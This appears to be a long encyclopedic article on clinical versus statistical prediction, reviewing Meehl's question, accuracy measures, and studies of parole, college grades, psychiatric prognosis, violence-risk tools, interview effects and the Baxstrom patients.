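# Clinical versus statistical prediction and the limits of unaided expert judgment

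## What is compared: expert judgment and fixed rules

In psychology and the study of decisions, the question of clinical versus statistical prediction is whether an expert should weigh the facts of a person's case in their head to predict its outcome, or a fixed procedure should combine them. The prediction might be whether a prisoner will reoffend or a student will pass. Researchers have compared the two methods since the 1920s, and the fixed procedures have usually done as well as the experts or better. The question takes its name from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl.

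An outcome is what later happened, and a cue is a fact about the case that someone uses to predict the outcome. In holistic judgment, which the older literature calls clinical judgment, an expert combines the cues informally into one verdict. A dean reading application files is judging clinically in this sense, and so is a committee. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) counts discussion at a case conference as part of the method. According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), Meehl deliberately kept the definition vague. It covers whatever goes on in a specialist's head, including the parts the specialist can't explain.

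A mechanical rule is a fixed procedure that always produces the same prediction from the same inputs, whether an expert or a clerk applies it. A statistical (or actuarial) rule is a mechanical rule whose weights or rates come from recorded past outcomes. The usual example is a regression equation, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, using the weights that best fit past cases. Many mechanical rules are not statistical. Recht gives the example of the income threshold for a tax credit, which is not derived from data on how earlier claimants fared.

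Authors in this field use these words loosely, which can mislead readers. Grove and Meehl use "actuarial" even for a 1928 parole score that simply counted the favourable facts in a prisoner's file, with no fitted weights. So a report that "the actuary" beat the clinician doesn't by itself mean that a formula tuned on data did so, because sometimes the winning method was a simple tally.

### Collecting facts and combining them

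Meehl's question concerns how information is combined, not how it is collected. It is therefore narrower than whether test scores are better than interviews, or numbers better than human perception. A psychologist who looks over a sheet of personality-test scores and forms an impression is using holistic judgment, even though the data are numbers. Conversely, a nurse can observe what a formula cannot, and a chart note that a patient seems "withdrawn" can go into the formula as one cue among others, as Grove and Meehl point out.

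*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes a study from Meehl's book that separates observing a case from combining the observations. Skilled readers rated fairly complex features of each case from records of initial interviews, and a crude formula combined their ratings into an index. On 47 cases not used to build it, the index correlated 0.52 with later ratings of "movement" (roughly, whether the case had improved), on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With so few cases, the true correlation could easily be 0.3 or 0.7. Three of the readers also made their own yes-or-no predictions from the same interviews, but those predictions had no validity and the readers did not agree with one another. The readers had clearly noticed something relevant in the interviews, but they failed to combine what they noticed into valid predictions.

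### Meehl's question

Meehl asked which way of combining the same facts about a case, expert judgment or a fixed rule, better predicts which of a few possible outcomes will occur.

The wording follows Recht's restatement. The outcomes must form a short list, often just yes or no. The question might be whether an applicant will do well in law school, whether a prisoner will commit a crime if released, or whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide unless admitted to a hospital. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what is troubling a patient and why. The facts must also be fixed in advance and in a form that a rule can take as input, though an expert may have to make the observations that put them in that form.

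Practitioners have often replied that they use both methods and see no conflict between them. Grove and Meehl accept this for research, where any sensible person learns from both case studies and statistics, but not for decisions. In their example, a formula predicts that an applicant to dental school will succeed, while the admissions committee, reading the same file, predicts failure. The school cannot both admit and reject the applicant, so someone has to know which kind of forecast tends to be right. Grove and Meehl also argue that therapists who say they aim to change behaviour rather than predict it still make predictions, because choosing one treatment over another means predicting that it is more likely to lead to a good outcome.

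### Can class frequencies predict an individual?

In the 1940s many psychologists doubted that the question made sense. Their field was divided between the study of single lives, called idiographic, and the search for general laws, called nomothetic. Gordon Allport, a leading personality psychologist, made the idiographic objection in 1942, in a passage that Meehl quoted in his book and Recht reprints. Psychological causation, Allport wrote, is "always personal and never actuarial". If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, that delinquent is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and anyone who knew all the causes at work in his life could tell which.

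The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, an early advocate of the randomised trial, met the same complaint from doctors. His reply answers Allport well enough, though Hill was not writing about him. In *The clinical trial*, Hill (1952) argued that if each patient is unique, "the bottom falls out of the clinical approach as well as the statistical". A doctor who prefers one treatment does so because of what happened to earlier patients, perhaps two or three, perhaps twenty. The doctor is also inferring from a class to an individual, but with a smaller class and no written count.

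Hill's argument implies that an expert who rejects statistics because each case is unique can't also claim to learn from experience. It doesn't show that counting past cases works better than remembering them, which only a comparison of results can settle. Recht places Meehl between Allport and Hill, and closer to Hill.

Allport may well be right that the delinquent's future is already fixed, but the forecaster never has Allport's full list of causes. A probability of this kind describes what the forecaster can know about the case. Grove and Meehl offer a thought experiment in which a dictator makes a prisoner play Russian roulette once and lets him choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with five live rounds and the other with one. The prisoner should take the revolver with one round, even though there is no long run to average over. Once the cylinder has stopped, the chamber under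 the hammer either holds a round or does not, which is the certainty Allport described, but the prisoner can't use that certainty because he can't see into the chamber.

Grove and Meehl concede that one real difficulty remains, because any person belongs to many classes at once. A 25-year-old burglar with a steady job belongs to the classes of burglars, 25-year-olds and employed men, and the reoffending rates of the three groups may differ. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Whoever builds a rule settles it by choosing the cues in advance, and can choose badly.

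### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair test, the expert and the rule predict the same outcome for the same cases from the same or nearly the same information, and the rule is tested on cases that were not used to build it. Many published studies fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and knowing which side each failure favours helps in interpreting their results.

Some researchers let their experts set difficult cases aside as doubtful, while the rule had to give a prediction for everyone. Experts who can skip the hard cases will look more accurate than they would if they had to judge them all. Grove and Meehl excluded such comparisons from their review of 136 studies, unless "doubtful" evidently meant "maybe", in which case they scored it as a middle value between yes and no.

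In most of the included studies, the expert had all the information the rule had and more, often including an interview. In none did the rule have more. Grove and Meehl argue that this imbalance doesn't undermine the finding that rules do well, because it can only favor the expert. That seems right if extra information helps, and it sometimes helps a great deal, as when an expert predicting whether a regular cinema-goer will see a film learns that the person has just broken a leg. But extra information can also distract. A study in which the expert does worse despite knowing more is therefore good evidence about which forecast to trust, but somewhat weaker evidence about which method combines information better.

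The expert and the rule must predict the same outcome, and preferably nobody who made the predictions should influence how it is recorded. In 1941, Wittman compared how well a 30-item scale and psychiatric staff predicted the response of patients with schizophrenia to electroshock therapy. Staff later met to judge how the patients had done. Grove and Meehl suspect that the earlier forecasts influenced those judgments, which would have raised the psychiatrists' measured accuracy.

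A rule needs to be tested on cases that were not used to build it, because some of its fitted weights will reflect accidents of the original sample and make it look more accurate there. This test is called cross-validation. For the index built from interview ratings, the correlation was 0.62 on the original cases and 0.52 on new ones. Meehl admitted, in a passage reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that some of the studies he relied on had skipped this step, which biased them in favour of the rule. He added that only seven of the studies with several cues used efficiently fitted weights. In eight others, the researchers had set the weights by judgment or some other rough method, and a rule whose weights were not fitted to the original cases loses little accuracy on new ones.

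The same caution applies to people, because one clinician in a study would probably score highest even if all of them were guessing. Defenders of experts sometimes propose that the best clinician in a study should represent the profession. Meehl wanted evidence that this clinician would also come first on later cases before he would credit skill over luck.

### Measuring accuracy

If 20 out of 100 parolees reoffend, the base rate (the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs) is 20%.

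The simplest score is the hit rate, the percentage of predictions that turn out correct. If 20 of 100 people reoffend, someone who predicts that nobody will scores 80% without having learned anything about any of them.

Now suppose that a rule marks 30 of the parolees as likely to reoffend.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as likely | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Not marked | 6 | 64 | 70 |
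| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The rule is correct 14 + 64 = 78 times out of 100, so its hit rate is 78%, slightly below the 80% from predicting "nobody". Yet the rule is more useful, because 47% of the parolees it marked reoffended, against 9% of the rest. The hit rate doesn't reflect this because it counts a false alarm and a missed reoffender as equal errors, and because "no" is usually correct when the base rate is low. A hit rate therefore means little without the base rate. For example, 80% would be impressive in a group where half reoffend.

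Correlation is a better measure. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and outcomes vary together. If each mark and each reoffence is scored as 1 and everything else as 0, the rule's correlation is (14 × 64 − 16 × 6) / √(30 × 70 × 20 × 80), or about 0.44. The correlation is undefined for the forecast "nobody reoffends" because that forecast never varies.

The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Pairing each of the 20 reoffenders with each of the 80 others makes 1,600 pairs. The rule ranks the reoffender higher in 896 pairs and lower in 96, and the remaining 608 are ties, which count half. The total is 1,200 out of 1,600, an AUC of 0.75. Predicting that nobody reoffends ties every pair, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

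The correlation and the AUC can both be high while the stated risks are badly wrong. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the rule assigns a risk of 45% to the marked group and 10% to the rest, it is well calibrated, because the true shares are 47% and 9%. If it assigned 90% and 50% instead, the ranking would be the same and the AUC would still be 0.75, but a parole board that believed those figures would keep far too many people in prison. Conversely, a forecaster who gives every parolee a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated for the group but can't tell any two of them apart.

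### When nobody has recorded any outcomes

All of these scores depend on a record of what happened. People who must judge a new AI system before its release may have no such record for the harms that worry them most. Their judgment may go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This raises a further question that Meehl's studies could not test directly: how much weight should an assessor's verdict get when there are no recorded outcomes to check it against?

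## Expert and rule on the same cases: parole, admissions, psychiatry and medicine

### Parole in Illinois

The earliest comparison of experts with a rule that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess, working with the Illinois parole board, wanted to know which facts in a prisoner's file were associated with success on parole. According to Recht, Burgess hoped a score would make parole decisions fairer and less political. He assembled 21 factors, including the type of offence, the prisoner's age, his criminal record and whether he had held a job. Each factor counted 1 if favourable and 0 if not, and a prisoner's score was the total.

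Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints Burgess's results:

| Favourable factors | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Only one of the 68 men at the top of the scale violated parole, and Burgess classed that violation as minor. At the bottom, 19 of 25 men violated parole. But few men were at either end. The largest group, more than a quarter of the prisoners, scored between 7 and 9. In that group 44% violated parole, so the score predicted their outcomes little better than a coin toss.

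Prison psychiatrists had also classed the men as likely to violate, unlikely to violate or doubtful. Published accounts differ on how the psychiatrists compared with the score. Recht reports that the score was correct for 86% of the men it marked as safe and 51% of those it marked as violators. Meehl's book, in a passage reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives 76% and 69%. Both pairs can be calculated from Burgess's table. Recht's figures treat ten or more favourable factors as a forecast of success, and Meehl's match a cut-off of seven.

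| | Forecasts of success that were right | Forecasts of violation that were right |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Score, cut-off at ten | 86% | 51% |
| Score, cut-off at seven | 76% | 69% |

Meehl concluded from his figures that the psychiatrists were slightly better at picking successes and clearly worse at picking failures. With the cut-off at ten, the psychiatrists lose their small advantage, because the score does at least as well as either of them on both successes and failures. Moving the cut-off trades one kind of accuracy for the other. A cut-off of seven marks only the 110 worst risks as violators, while ten marks 397 men, many of them borderline. The fairest test would mark as many men as each psychiatrist did, but Burgess's presentation doesn't show how many men the psychiatrists left as doubtful.

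About 285 of the 1,000 men in the table violated parole, so predicting violation for men picked at random would have been right about 28.5% of the time. The first psychiatrist was right 30% of the time when he predicted a violation. If he judged much the same men, his warnings were almost worthless. The second psychiatrist's warnings were much better, and as good as the score's with the cut-off at ten.

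Burgess's score looks less impressive by the same standard. With the cut-off at ten, it was right about 72% of the time, while a forecast that nobody would violate parole would have been right 71.5% of the time. Moving the cut-off to seven raises the figure to 76%, or about 15% fewer errors than the blanket forecast. That was typical of the period. Schuessler describes a review by Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan of 22 published parole tables, in which the tables reduced errors by 16% on average. The results at the ends of Burgess's table are striking, but most prisoners were in the middle, where the available facts did not separate violators from the rest.

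Burgess did not test his score on fresh cases. Grove and Meehl think this hardly matters because, in their account, expert opinion had settled which factors were favourable and Burgess fitted no weights. Schuessler, however, writes that Burgess calculated the violation rate of each subgroup, such as men of a given nationality or men convicted of a given offence, and awarded a point for belonging to any subgroup whose rate was below average. On this account, Burgess chose the favourable factors partly from the outcomes of the same men he scored, and some small subgroups probably had below-average rates by chance. With so many cases, this probably inflated the score's accuracy only modestly, but its lead of one percentage point over the first psychiatrist's forecasts of success is still too small to rely on. The psychiatrists also had an advantage, because they could leave hard cases as doubtful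 while the score covered everyone.

Some basic facts about the study are also uncertain. Grove and Meehl refer to three psychiatrists, while Meehl's book mentions two. Burgess studied 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons, but the men in the reprinted table add up to exactly 1,000, so the table presumably covers a single prison.

### Parole tables on new prisoners

Later researchers tested parole tables on new cases, and the tables predicted poorly. Schuessler reports that Barkev Sanders built one from 5,683 federal prisoners who left prison in the year ending June 1934. Violation rates in that group changed steadily with the score. Sanders then scored 2,838 people paroled in the next six months, and their violation rates rose and fell across the scores in a pattern that could well have been due to chance.

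Sociologists in Illinois continued Burgess's work and in 1938 produced a new table from 9,000 cases and 27 factors. Michael Hakeem checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. On average, about 13% fewer of them violated parole than the table had forecast, and violations were below the forecast across the whole range of scores. Ohlin found the same drift among 8,013 parolees from 1936 to 1944. The table was miscalibrated because its stated risks were too high, and a board that relied on them would have expected too many violations even among its safest prisoners.

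Ohlin also found a way to correct the table every year from the newest parolees, without waiting for complete results. Parole in Illinois lasted five years, but the number of men who violated it in the first year was steadily related to the total over all five. These corrections made the forecast rates reasonably accurate, although Schuessler points out that an accurate table could still be little better than the overall rate at predicting which men would violate.

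Modern rules also lose accuracy on new groups. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (Sivak, Forsman and colleagues, 2026) tested FoVOx, a Swedish tool that estimates the risk that a patient leaving forensic psychiatric care will commit another violent crime. Its AUC was 0.77 when it was developed. Among 767 patients discharged between 2014 and 2023, it was 0.69 for violence within a year and 0.71 within two years. Unlike the original group, the new one excluded people treated in prison, so the passage of time may not explain the whole drop. The study did not score any clinicians, so it does not show whether they would have done better on the same patients.

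Schuessler also describes a parole study in which the experts were prisoners. In 1934 Ferris Laune asked several inmates how 150 men they knew would do on parole. He thought personal knowledge of a man might supplement the facts in his file, or even replace them. The inmates agreed with one another only moderately, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.62. By 1950 Ohlin and Richard Lawrence could check the outcomes of 110 of the men. The inmates' hunches had predicted slightly less well than Burgess's method, and neither had done much better than predicting from the overall rate.

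### College grades

The psychologist Theodore Sarbin studied 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota's arts college in the autumn of 1939, asking who could best predict their first-term grades. A clerk made the statistical forecasts by entering each student's high school rank and college aptitude test score into an equation. The equation came from an earlier group of students, so the study tested it on new cases.

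The experts were five counsellors from the university's student counselling bureau, four of whom had doctorates. For each student, one counsellor forecast grades on an eight-point scale. The counsellor had both of the clerk's numbers, along with a preliminary interviewer's notes and the results of further aptitude and achievement tests, a vocational interest test and a personality inventory. The student had also filled out an eight-page form on topics such as hobbies, siblings and whether there was a quiet place to study at home. The counsellor also interviewed the student before classes began.

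Among the 73 men, the counsellors' forecasts correlated 0.35 with the grades and the clerk's correlated 0.45. Among the 89 women, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.70. Both methods did far better for women than for men, and this difference was much larger than the gap between counsellor and clerk in either group.

Meehl's book reported no significant difference between the two methods. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl called the gap for men significant and put it at 8% of the variation in grades (0.45² − 0.35² = 0.08). Meehl's earlier reading seems safer, because a gap of this size could easily arise by chance with only 73 men. It is more certain that the interview and extra pages of information did not clearly give the counsellors an advantage over a clerk with two numbers.

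The study's design may have made the counsellors look less accurate than they were. Each counsellor saw different students, but Sarbin pooled all their forecasts when he calculated the correlations. If one counsellor was habitually generous and another strict, pooling would lower the correlation even if each had ranked their own students correctly.

*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* also reproduces a larger study by Melton, which scored 14 counsellors individually. The counsellors were graduate students in psychology or educational psychology, so they had less training than Sarbin's. They predicted the first-year grades of 543 new students immediately after interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. They had the two numbers used in the equation, again high school rank and a test score, as well as an English test, a checklist of personal problems and a four-page inventory.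 The equation's weights came from an earlier sample.

Melton measured the average distance between forecast and result, which was significantly smaller for the equation than for the counsellors. Eleven of the 14 counsellors did worse than the equation. The other three did better, but not by enough to rule out luck.

The counsellors also tended to predict higher grades than students earned. Optimism by itself increases the average error, so a counsellor who ranked every student correctly but set every forecast too high could lose to the equation on Melton's measure and still beat it on correlation. Melton's result is therefore good evidence that the equation's forecasts were closer to the actual grades, but weaker evidence that the counsellors couldn't tell strong students from weak ones.

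Melton also studied counsellors who knew the equation's forecast before making their own. Their forecasts tended to be less accurate than the equation alone, though the difference was of borderline significance. Counsellors who predicted poorly by themselves did as well as the good ones once they could use the statistical table.

In one case at Harvard, an expert predicted students' grades better than an equation did. Henry Chauncey, later president of the Educational Testing Service, described the case to Meehl in a letter. In 1936 three members of the freshman dean's office each predicted the first-year grades of the same 100 randomly chosen students. The equation used only high school ranks and entrance examination scores. The staff had these too, and also read letters of recommendation, lists of activities and each student's reasons for coming to Harvard. All four sets of predictions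 correlated between 0.60 and 0.70 with the grades. One staff member's predictions had the highest correlation, followed by the equation's and then those of the other two.

The winning dean's lead was too small to be significant with 100 students, and he was the best of three, which makes a lucky win more likely. But this study avoids the problem with Sarbin's, because every dean judged every student. It is probably the fairest of these three comparisons, and its result is close to a draw. However, Meehl knew of it only from correspondence.

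These studies all tested predictions of grades for students who had already enrolled, not decisions about whom to admit. Rejected applicants had no grades to compare with predictions, so it remains unknown how well a dean or an equation would have done across the whole applicant pool.

Graduate admissions gave a similar result. In 1971 the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that statistical forecasts of success in graduate school were more accurate than those of an admissions committee, even though the committee had more information. A student's earlier grade average alone also predicted success better than the committee did. In a later review, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes wrote that formulas with weights fitted to past results outperform intuition when both the cues and the outcome are numbers, using graduate grades as his example. The condition about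 numbers matters because a committee may value an applicant for reasons that a grade average does not record.

### Prognosis and diagnosis in psychiatry

The widest gap in these studies comes from Wittman's 1941 comparison of a 30-item scale with psychiatric staff in predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Hardly any of the items were measurements. Grove and Meehl describe items ranging from the duration of the psychosis to whether the patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic", a distinction from Freudian theory. Wittman chose the weights by judgment, based on how often and how strongly earlier studies had stressed each item. She did not fit them to these patients, so overfitting is less of a concern here. The staff made their predictions at a conference before treatment began.

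| Result of treatment | Psychiatrists correct | Scale correct | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |

Over all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. A forecast of "unimproved" for everybody would have been right 41% of the time, so by this measure the staff conference did only slightly better than that. The measure is a little hard on the psychiatrists, because it uses five categories and counts a forecast of "improved" as a complete miss if the patient turned out "much improved".

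An 81% hit rate over five categories is also suspiciously high, given how vague many of the items were. The staff who judged the results must have used some discretion in separating "slightly improved" from "improved". Their own earlier forecasts may have swayed them, which would have helped the psychiatrists, but knowing the patients' scale scores, if they did, would have helped the scale. The gap is too wide to dismiss, but the exact figures are less reliable than Sarbin's, because the outcome he used, students' grades, did not depend on what the counsellors had predicted.

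The items on Wittman's scale were the same kind of impressions that psychiatrists formed in their daily work, so the more accurate method still used the experts' perceptions. The scale replaced the last step, in which the staff turned their impressions into a forecast.

Lewis Goldberg's 1965 study examined diagnosis from test scores rather than prognosis from impressions. He used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire that yields scores on a set of scales, and compared novice and expert judges with a very large number of formulas for combining those scores. Psychologists had often claimed that interpreting the scores skillfully meant seeing patterns, because the meaning of a high score on one scale might depend on whether a second scale was high or low. Formulas can also include such patterns, and Meehl called those formulas configural.

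In the studies that Grove and Meehl collected, configural formulas beat simpler ones on average, but almost all of that advantage came from Goldberg's study. Without it, the two kinds of formula differed by only about two percentage points in how far they outperformed clinicians. Anyone who tries many formulas should expect a few to do well by luck, so a formula chosen because it did best needs a further test on new patients.

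### Violence risk in early-psychosis services

Most of these comparisons are more than fifty years old, and modern clinicians might do better. *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis* (Whiting, Mallett and colleagues, 2023) compared clinicians with a rule in two English services for people with a suspected first episode of psychosis. It used the records of 1,145 people assessed in person between 2012 and 2018. The outcome was violence in the following year, defined as either a violent offence in police records or an incident in the health records that involved a weapon or an injury. By this definition, 131 people (11%) were violent.

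The rule was the Oxford Mental Illness and Violence tool (OxMIV), which its developers built from Swedish population registers. It uses 16 facts, such as age, sex, previous violent crime, drug misuse and income, gives each a fitted weight, and produces a percentage risk of violence over the next 12 months. Clinicians can complete it in minutes during an ordinary assessment. To compare this with clinicians' judgments, Whiting and colleagues checked whether notes written around the time of each assessment showed that the clinician had identified a risk of violence.

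Medical studies of this kind report sensitivity, the share of people with the outcome whom a method marks as at risk, and specificity, the share of people without the outcome whom it leaves unmarked. Whiting and colleagues marked someone as at risk under OxMIV if the estimated risk was 10% or more. The number of people the tool marked and both overall hit rates below are calculated from their figures.

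| | Clinicians | OxMIV |
|---|---|---|
| People marked as at risk | 167 | about 440 |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 71% |
| Specificity | 89% | 66% |
| Marked people who became violent | 31% | 22% |
| Overall hit rate | 83% | about 67% |

The clinicians' forecasts were correct much more often than OxMIV's, but forecasting that nobody would be violent would have been correct more often than either, at 89%. The clinicians missed 79 of the 131 people who became violent. They had identified a risk in only about half of the 103 people who disclosed a previous violent offence. OxMIV would have given the people they missed an average risk of 18%, well above the cut-off.

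OxMIV correctly flagged about 41 more people who became violent, but it also flagged about 230 more who did not, which is between five and six extra false alarms for each extra person found. Many services would accept that trade-off if a flag leads to help with drug misuse or closer follow-up, but they shouldn't if it leads to detention. Whiting and colleagues support the first kind of use and write that anything linked to the tool must be harmless to the people it flags wrongly. They also want it to complement clinical judgment, not replace it.

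Comparing the two methods at one cut-off can be misleading, because the tool marked more than twice as many people as the clinicians did. Whiting and colleagues therefore also calculated net benefit, which is the number of violent people a method finds, minus a penalty for each false alarm. At a threshold of 10%, missing one violent person counts as much as nine false alarms, so each false alarm subtracts one ninth of a point. From the figures above, the clinicians score about 52 − 115/9 = 39, and OxMIV scores about 93 − 345/9 = 55. They report that the tool scored higher than the clinicians across a sensible range of penalties.

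OxMIV's AUC was 0.75, but comparing that directly with the clinicians' yes-or-no judgments would be unfair, because a percentage can rank people more finely. If both methods are treated as yes-or-no judgments, the AUC is about 0.64 for the clinicians and 0.69 for OxMIV at the 10% cut-off, so the tool's lead looks real but modest. Part of its practical advantage is that a service can move the cut-off to suit its purpose, which it can't do with a note that records only "risk identified".

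Several features of the study favour the tool. Nobody had asked the clinicians for a forecast. They wrote their notes to guide care, and a clinician who thought violence possible but not pressing may have written nothing, which would count as a miss. The original version of OxMIV also underestimated the risk in these services, predicting less than a fifth of the violence that occurred, so Whiting and colleagues refitted the constant in its formula to these same patients. Refitting did not change the ranking of patients or the AUC, but it changed who scored above 10%, so the figures at that cut-off are not a fully independent test. The AUC was lower than the 0.89 in the Swedish data.

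A further difficulty is that nearly half of the records did not say whether a parent or sibling had committed a violent crime. Whiting and colleagues estimated the missing entries from all the other data, including whether the person later became violent. This is a standard research method, but a clinician using the tool on the day of the assessment would not know what the person later did. Seena Fazel, who led the team that developed OxMIV, also co-wrote the study.

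The clinicians' score has another problem that is harder to fix. A clinician who writes that a patient may become violent can also change the treatment or arrange closer follow-up. If that prevents the violence, the records will show a false alarm. The OxMIV scores avoid this problem because the researchers calculated them years later, too late to affect anyone's care.

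## What happened when expert decisions were overruled

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A clinician's warning can prevent the violence it predicts, but the patient stays in the records. When a parole board refuses parole, there is even less to check, because nobody learns how the prisoner would have behaved outside. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because the data contain an outcome (the "label") only for the people the decision-maker let through. The same gap arises when a university rejects an applicant or a developer withholds an AI system.

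Suppose two parole boards each consider 100 prisoners.

| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 60 |
| Released and reoffended | 12 | 12 |
| Kept in prison | 40 | 40 |
| Kept in prison, but would have reoffended if released | 30 | 8 |

The boards' files contain only the first three rows, so both boards can claim that 80% of their releases went well. Board A is very good at its job, since 75% of the men it kept would have reoffended. Board B did no better than picking at random, because the men it kept were no more likely to reoffend than the men it released. It also kept 32 men who would not have reoffended, which its files don't show.

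The gap can also make experts look worse than they are. If an admissions committee is good at spotting motivation and admits only motivated applicants, motivation will barely vary among its students. The committee's ratings will then hardly correlate with grades, even if the committee used them to reject many applicants who would have failed. Dawes's comparison of a formula with a graduate admissions committee may be somewhat biased in this way.

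The gap also affects statistical rules. If a judge releases young defendants only when their parents come to court, and the file doesn't record whether the parents came, a rule fitted to the released defendants will underestimate the risk posed by young defendants in general.

Evaluating either expert or statistical prediction properly requires knowing what happens to people the expert would have turned away. Experts rarely volunteer to test this, but legislatures and courts have occasionally forced them to.

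### Rejected applicants at a Texas medical school

In 1979 the Texas legislature suddenly required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students. The school filled the places with applicants it had rejected largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews, in which each interviewer asks whatever seems useful. The school, now called McGovern Medical School, gives its normal class size by that year as 200, so these applicants would have made up about a quarter of the class.

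DeVaul and colleagues followed both groups through medical school and one year of postgraduate training, and published the results in 1987. According to the summary in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2012), the students the school had first rejected did not differ meaningfully from the others in dropout rate, academic and clinical performance, or honours earned. Dana and colleagues conclude that the expense of having faculty interview every applicant was apparently wasted.

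That conclusion goes a little too far. With 50 students in one group and about 150 in the other, chance could hide a real difference. If about one student in ten dropped out, for example, the margin of error on the gap between the groups would be roughly ten percentage points. The 50 were also only some of the rejected applicants, and the interviewers may have been right about a few of the others, who were not admitted. The follow-up ended after the first postgraduate year, so it couldn't detect differences in how the students later practised medicine.

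This comparison did not include a statistical rule either. The episode is good evidence that the interviewers' preferences were poor predictors of which of these students would do better, but a rule might have done no better.

### Can an interview make predictions worse?

An interview that doesn't improve predictions might still be worth having, for instance if it makes a good applicant more likely to accept a place. Dana and colleagues knew of no study that had compared the same people's predictions with and without an interview to test whether interviews reduce accuracy, so they ran an experiment with 76 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University.

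Each participant interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for a particular term. Most also predicted the grades of a second student they had not met. Participants had both students' earlier grade averages, and the experimenters told them that this number alone was the best statistical predictor at the university. No outcomes were missing, because every interviewee was already enrolled and had grades for that term.

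The predictions correlated 0.61 with the actual grades when there was no interview, but only 0.31 after an interview. The earlier grade average alone would have given a correlation of 0.65. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, in which people rely less on a good cue when they also receive irrelevant details.

In one version of the experiment, interviewees secretly answered the yes-or-no questions in the second half of the interview using a code based on the first letters of each question's last two words, so their answers had nothing to do with the truth. The participants' predictions were no less accurate after these interviews, and they rated the interviews as no less informative.

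The first experiment involved only five interviewees and seven term averages, so one or two students with an unusual term could change the correlations substantially. In a second experiment, 64 participants watched recorded interviews with eight other students, and the correlation was almost the same with the interviews (0.28) as without them (0.26). When the two experiments were combined, predictions made without an interview were still more accurate. The participants were students, not admissions officers, and experienced interviewers might ask better questions. But the experiments provide no evidence that an informal conversation adds useful information to a grade average, and some reason to think it can make predictions worse.

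### The Baxstrom patients

A court ruling produced a similar test for psychiatry. New York had moved a prisoner, Johnnie Baxstrom, to Dannemora State Hospital, a secure institution for prisoners who became mentally ill, and kept him there after his sentence ended in 1961. In February 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state had denied him equal protection of the law. New York then had to transfer nearly a thousand patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to ordinary civil mental hospitals. The state had considered these patients too dangerous for civil hospitals.

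*Follow-Up on Baxstrom Patients Returned to Hospitals for the Criminally Insane* (1973) reports that only 26 of 967 transferred patients (2.7%) returned to a secure hospital between 1966 and 1970. Those 26 tended to be younger and to have more serious criminal records, but no factor or combination of factors significantly distinguished them from the rest.

A low return rate shows that civil hospitals could manage these patients. To find out how they would behave in the community, Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza, two sociologists at New York's Department of Mental Hygiene, studied 98 patients whom the civil hospitals later released. Police arrested 20 of them, but many of the charges were for offences such as public drunkenness or vagrancy. The sociologists therefore looked at what each patient had done and counted only homicide, rape, robbery, manslaughter and assault, including violence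 that had sent a patient back to hospital without an arrest. By this measure, 14 of the 98 patients (14%) were violent.

The sociologists also found that age and a criminal history score separated the violent patients from the others fairly well. The score ran from 0 to 15 and was based on juvenile record, number of arrests, violent convictions and the seriousness of the original offence.

| | Violent | Not violent | Share violent |
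|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 with a score of 5 or more | 11 | 25 | 31% |
| Everyone else | 3 | 59 | 5% |

If the state had detained everyone in the top row, it would have prevented 11 of the 14 cases of violence but locked up 25 people who harmed nobody. Counting both kinds of mistake equally, this rule makes 28 errors, while predicting that nobody will be violent makes 14. The low base rate causes the same problem as with Burgess's parolees. The sociologists also chose the two cut-offs after seeing the outcomes, so the rule would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

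The Baxstrom figures are strong evidence against the judgment that these patients were too dangerous to move, but weaker evidence about psychiatric prediction in general. The patients were middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals, so some may have been dangerous when they arrived but become less so over time. Staff at the civil hospitals also chose which patients to release, presumably starting with the safer ones. The 14% figure therefore has its own selective labels problem, and might have been higher if every patient had been released.

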